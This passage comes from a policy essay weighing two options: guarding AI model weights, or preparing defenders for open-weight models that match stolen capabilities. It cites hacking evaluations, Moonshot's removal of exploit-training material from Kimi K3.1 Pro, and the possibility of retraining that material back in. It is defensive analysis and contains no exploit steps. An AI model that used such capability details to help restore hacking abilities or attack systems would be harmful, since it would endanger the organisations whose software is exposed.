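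The trial is reassuring about novices using the models of that time. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who may lack one piece of knowledge rather than basic laboratory skills, and about the much stronger models of late 2026. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit, and even a small increase in the chance of success would matter if the result were an epidemic.

Physical obstacles also give defenders places to intervene. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. These forms of adaptation work whether or not the attacker used AI, but they take years to build, and none removes the danger as completely as a software patch can.

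### How soon open models catch up

One objection to spending heavily on security is that a thief gains a few months at most if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. Banerjee makes a version of this point when he doubts that other states would pay much for stolen weights.

Measurements of the gap broadly support him. AISI found that in July 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry later got a similar result for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

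An average can hide larger gaps in particular skills. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, worked with AISI in July to test Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 failed to take full control through any of them, while the most capable models succeeded with 20 on average. But its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out only three months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks.

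Stealing an AI model today would still give attackers abilities that they cannot download. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest simulated network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's two models broke into that network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had switched off their hacking safeguards for the test, so the tested models were closer to what a thief would have than to what ordinary customers get.

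In the invented example, a thief who gets the model six months before everyone else can exploit six flaws in that time, which adds 1.8 billion machine-days of exposure. AISI describes the gap before similar models become available without safeguards as time for defenders to prepare. An undetected theft would end that time without defenders knowing.

The gap is longer if the stolen model has not been released. If open models are six months behind released ones, a thief who takes a model three months before its release is nine months ahead of open models. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that China could use such a model for military hacking and transfer its abilities to smaller, cheaper models. Banerjee considers an unreleased model especially valuable if it speeds up AI research, because the thief could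 then use it to build better models.

He also thinks that a government would be unlikely to publish stolen weights, because of the diplomatic consequences. If so, a government that stole weights would be more likely to use them quietly, as the Chinese groups used NSA tools, than to release them as the Shadow Brokers did. But if the Shadow Brokers worked for Russia, as some investigators suspected, then a government has already accepted such consequences.

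### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Catch-up also depends on what open-weight developers choose to release. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had not set out to build a hacking model. The ability came from security material in the general training data and from security exercises in a later stage of training, when the model learned by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

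The company then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
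| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material | 90.5% |

Moonshot's precaution had a small effect. It doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the released version still solved far more tasks than K3. An attacker can also try more than one flaw. If success with each flaw were independent, the released model would have a 96% chance of exploiting at least one of two, compared with 99% for the version without the precaution. Someone with enough computing power could also try to train the missing material back in.

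It may be impossible to remove much more without making the model worse at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. A model that can work with complicated code that well already has much of the ability needed to find mistakes in it.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending the limits of hacking ability with an open release. It did not promise to make the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but Maier objected that outsiders could not check this. AISI's later comparison with a model from June is consistent with Moonshot's claim, though AISI tested attacks on networks, not the exploit tasks that Moonshot used.

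The company also argued that open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This is true, but removing the hacking material presumably made the model less useful to defenders too, since a working exploit can show them which flaws are urgent, as one did with PHP.

### Guarding weights or preparing for their spread

The case for guarding weights is strongest where adaptation is slowest, as in biology. Even a delay of several months would give health agencies more time, and the delay could be much longer if open-weight developers also held back the most dangerous abilities. Weights are also easier to guard than an agency's whole library of tools. Nevo describes a company where 50 people can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about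 36%. With only five such people, it would be about 90%. The NSA's trouble with Harold Martin and Nghia Hoang Pho suggests that limiting access is worth the inconvenience.

To reach the two highest of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for protecting insights, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations, split the researchers into isolated groups and get help from the government. These rules would slow research on making models safer as well as more capable.

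Adaptation works however attackers get a model, even if they download it legally or steal it without anyone discovering the theft. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that AI's progress changes the risks for all organisations, most of which have no influence over how AI companies store their weights. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders the dangers of open models after the many serious flaws disclosed in October 2026. He is somewhat encouraged by reports that security teams are strained, because it means people are working to fix the problem. The strain could equally mean that too few people are working on it.

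Defenders can also need more time to adapt than guarding a model gives them. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving trusted defenders a model four months before everyone else. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months was enough. Verizon found that half of vulnerable systems were patched in 55 days. At that pace, about 22% would still be unpatched after four months, even if the patch came out on the first day.

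The two approaches compete for the same security engineers, and they conflict most directly over access. Defenders need to use a powerful model before attackers do, but each additional company with access gives attackers another way to reach it, as the reported misuse of Mythos Preview shows. The approaches also conflict over secrecy. A company protecting an unreleased model has reason to keep quiet about what the model can do, but software makers need to know what attacks to expect. The NSA faced a similar choice over whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

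AI companies can avoid part of the conflict by letting defenders use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the companies' servers. An intruder could misuse that access, but the company can shut the access off. Remote access is less helpful to a hospital or government agency that cannot send its code and data to an outside company. Such an organisation may have to wait until it can download a model, when attackers can download it too.
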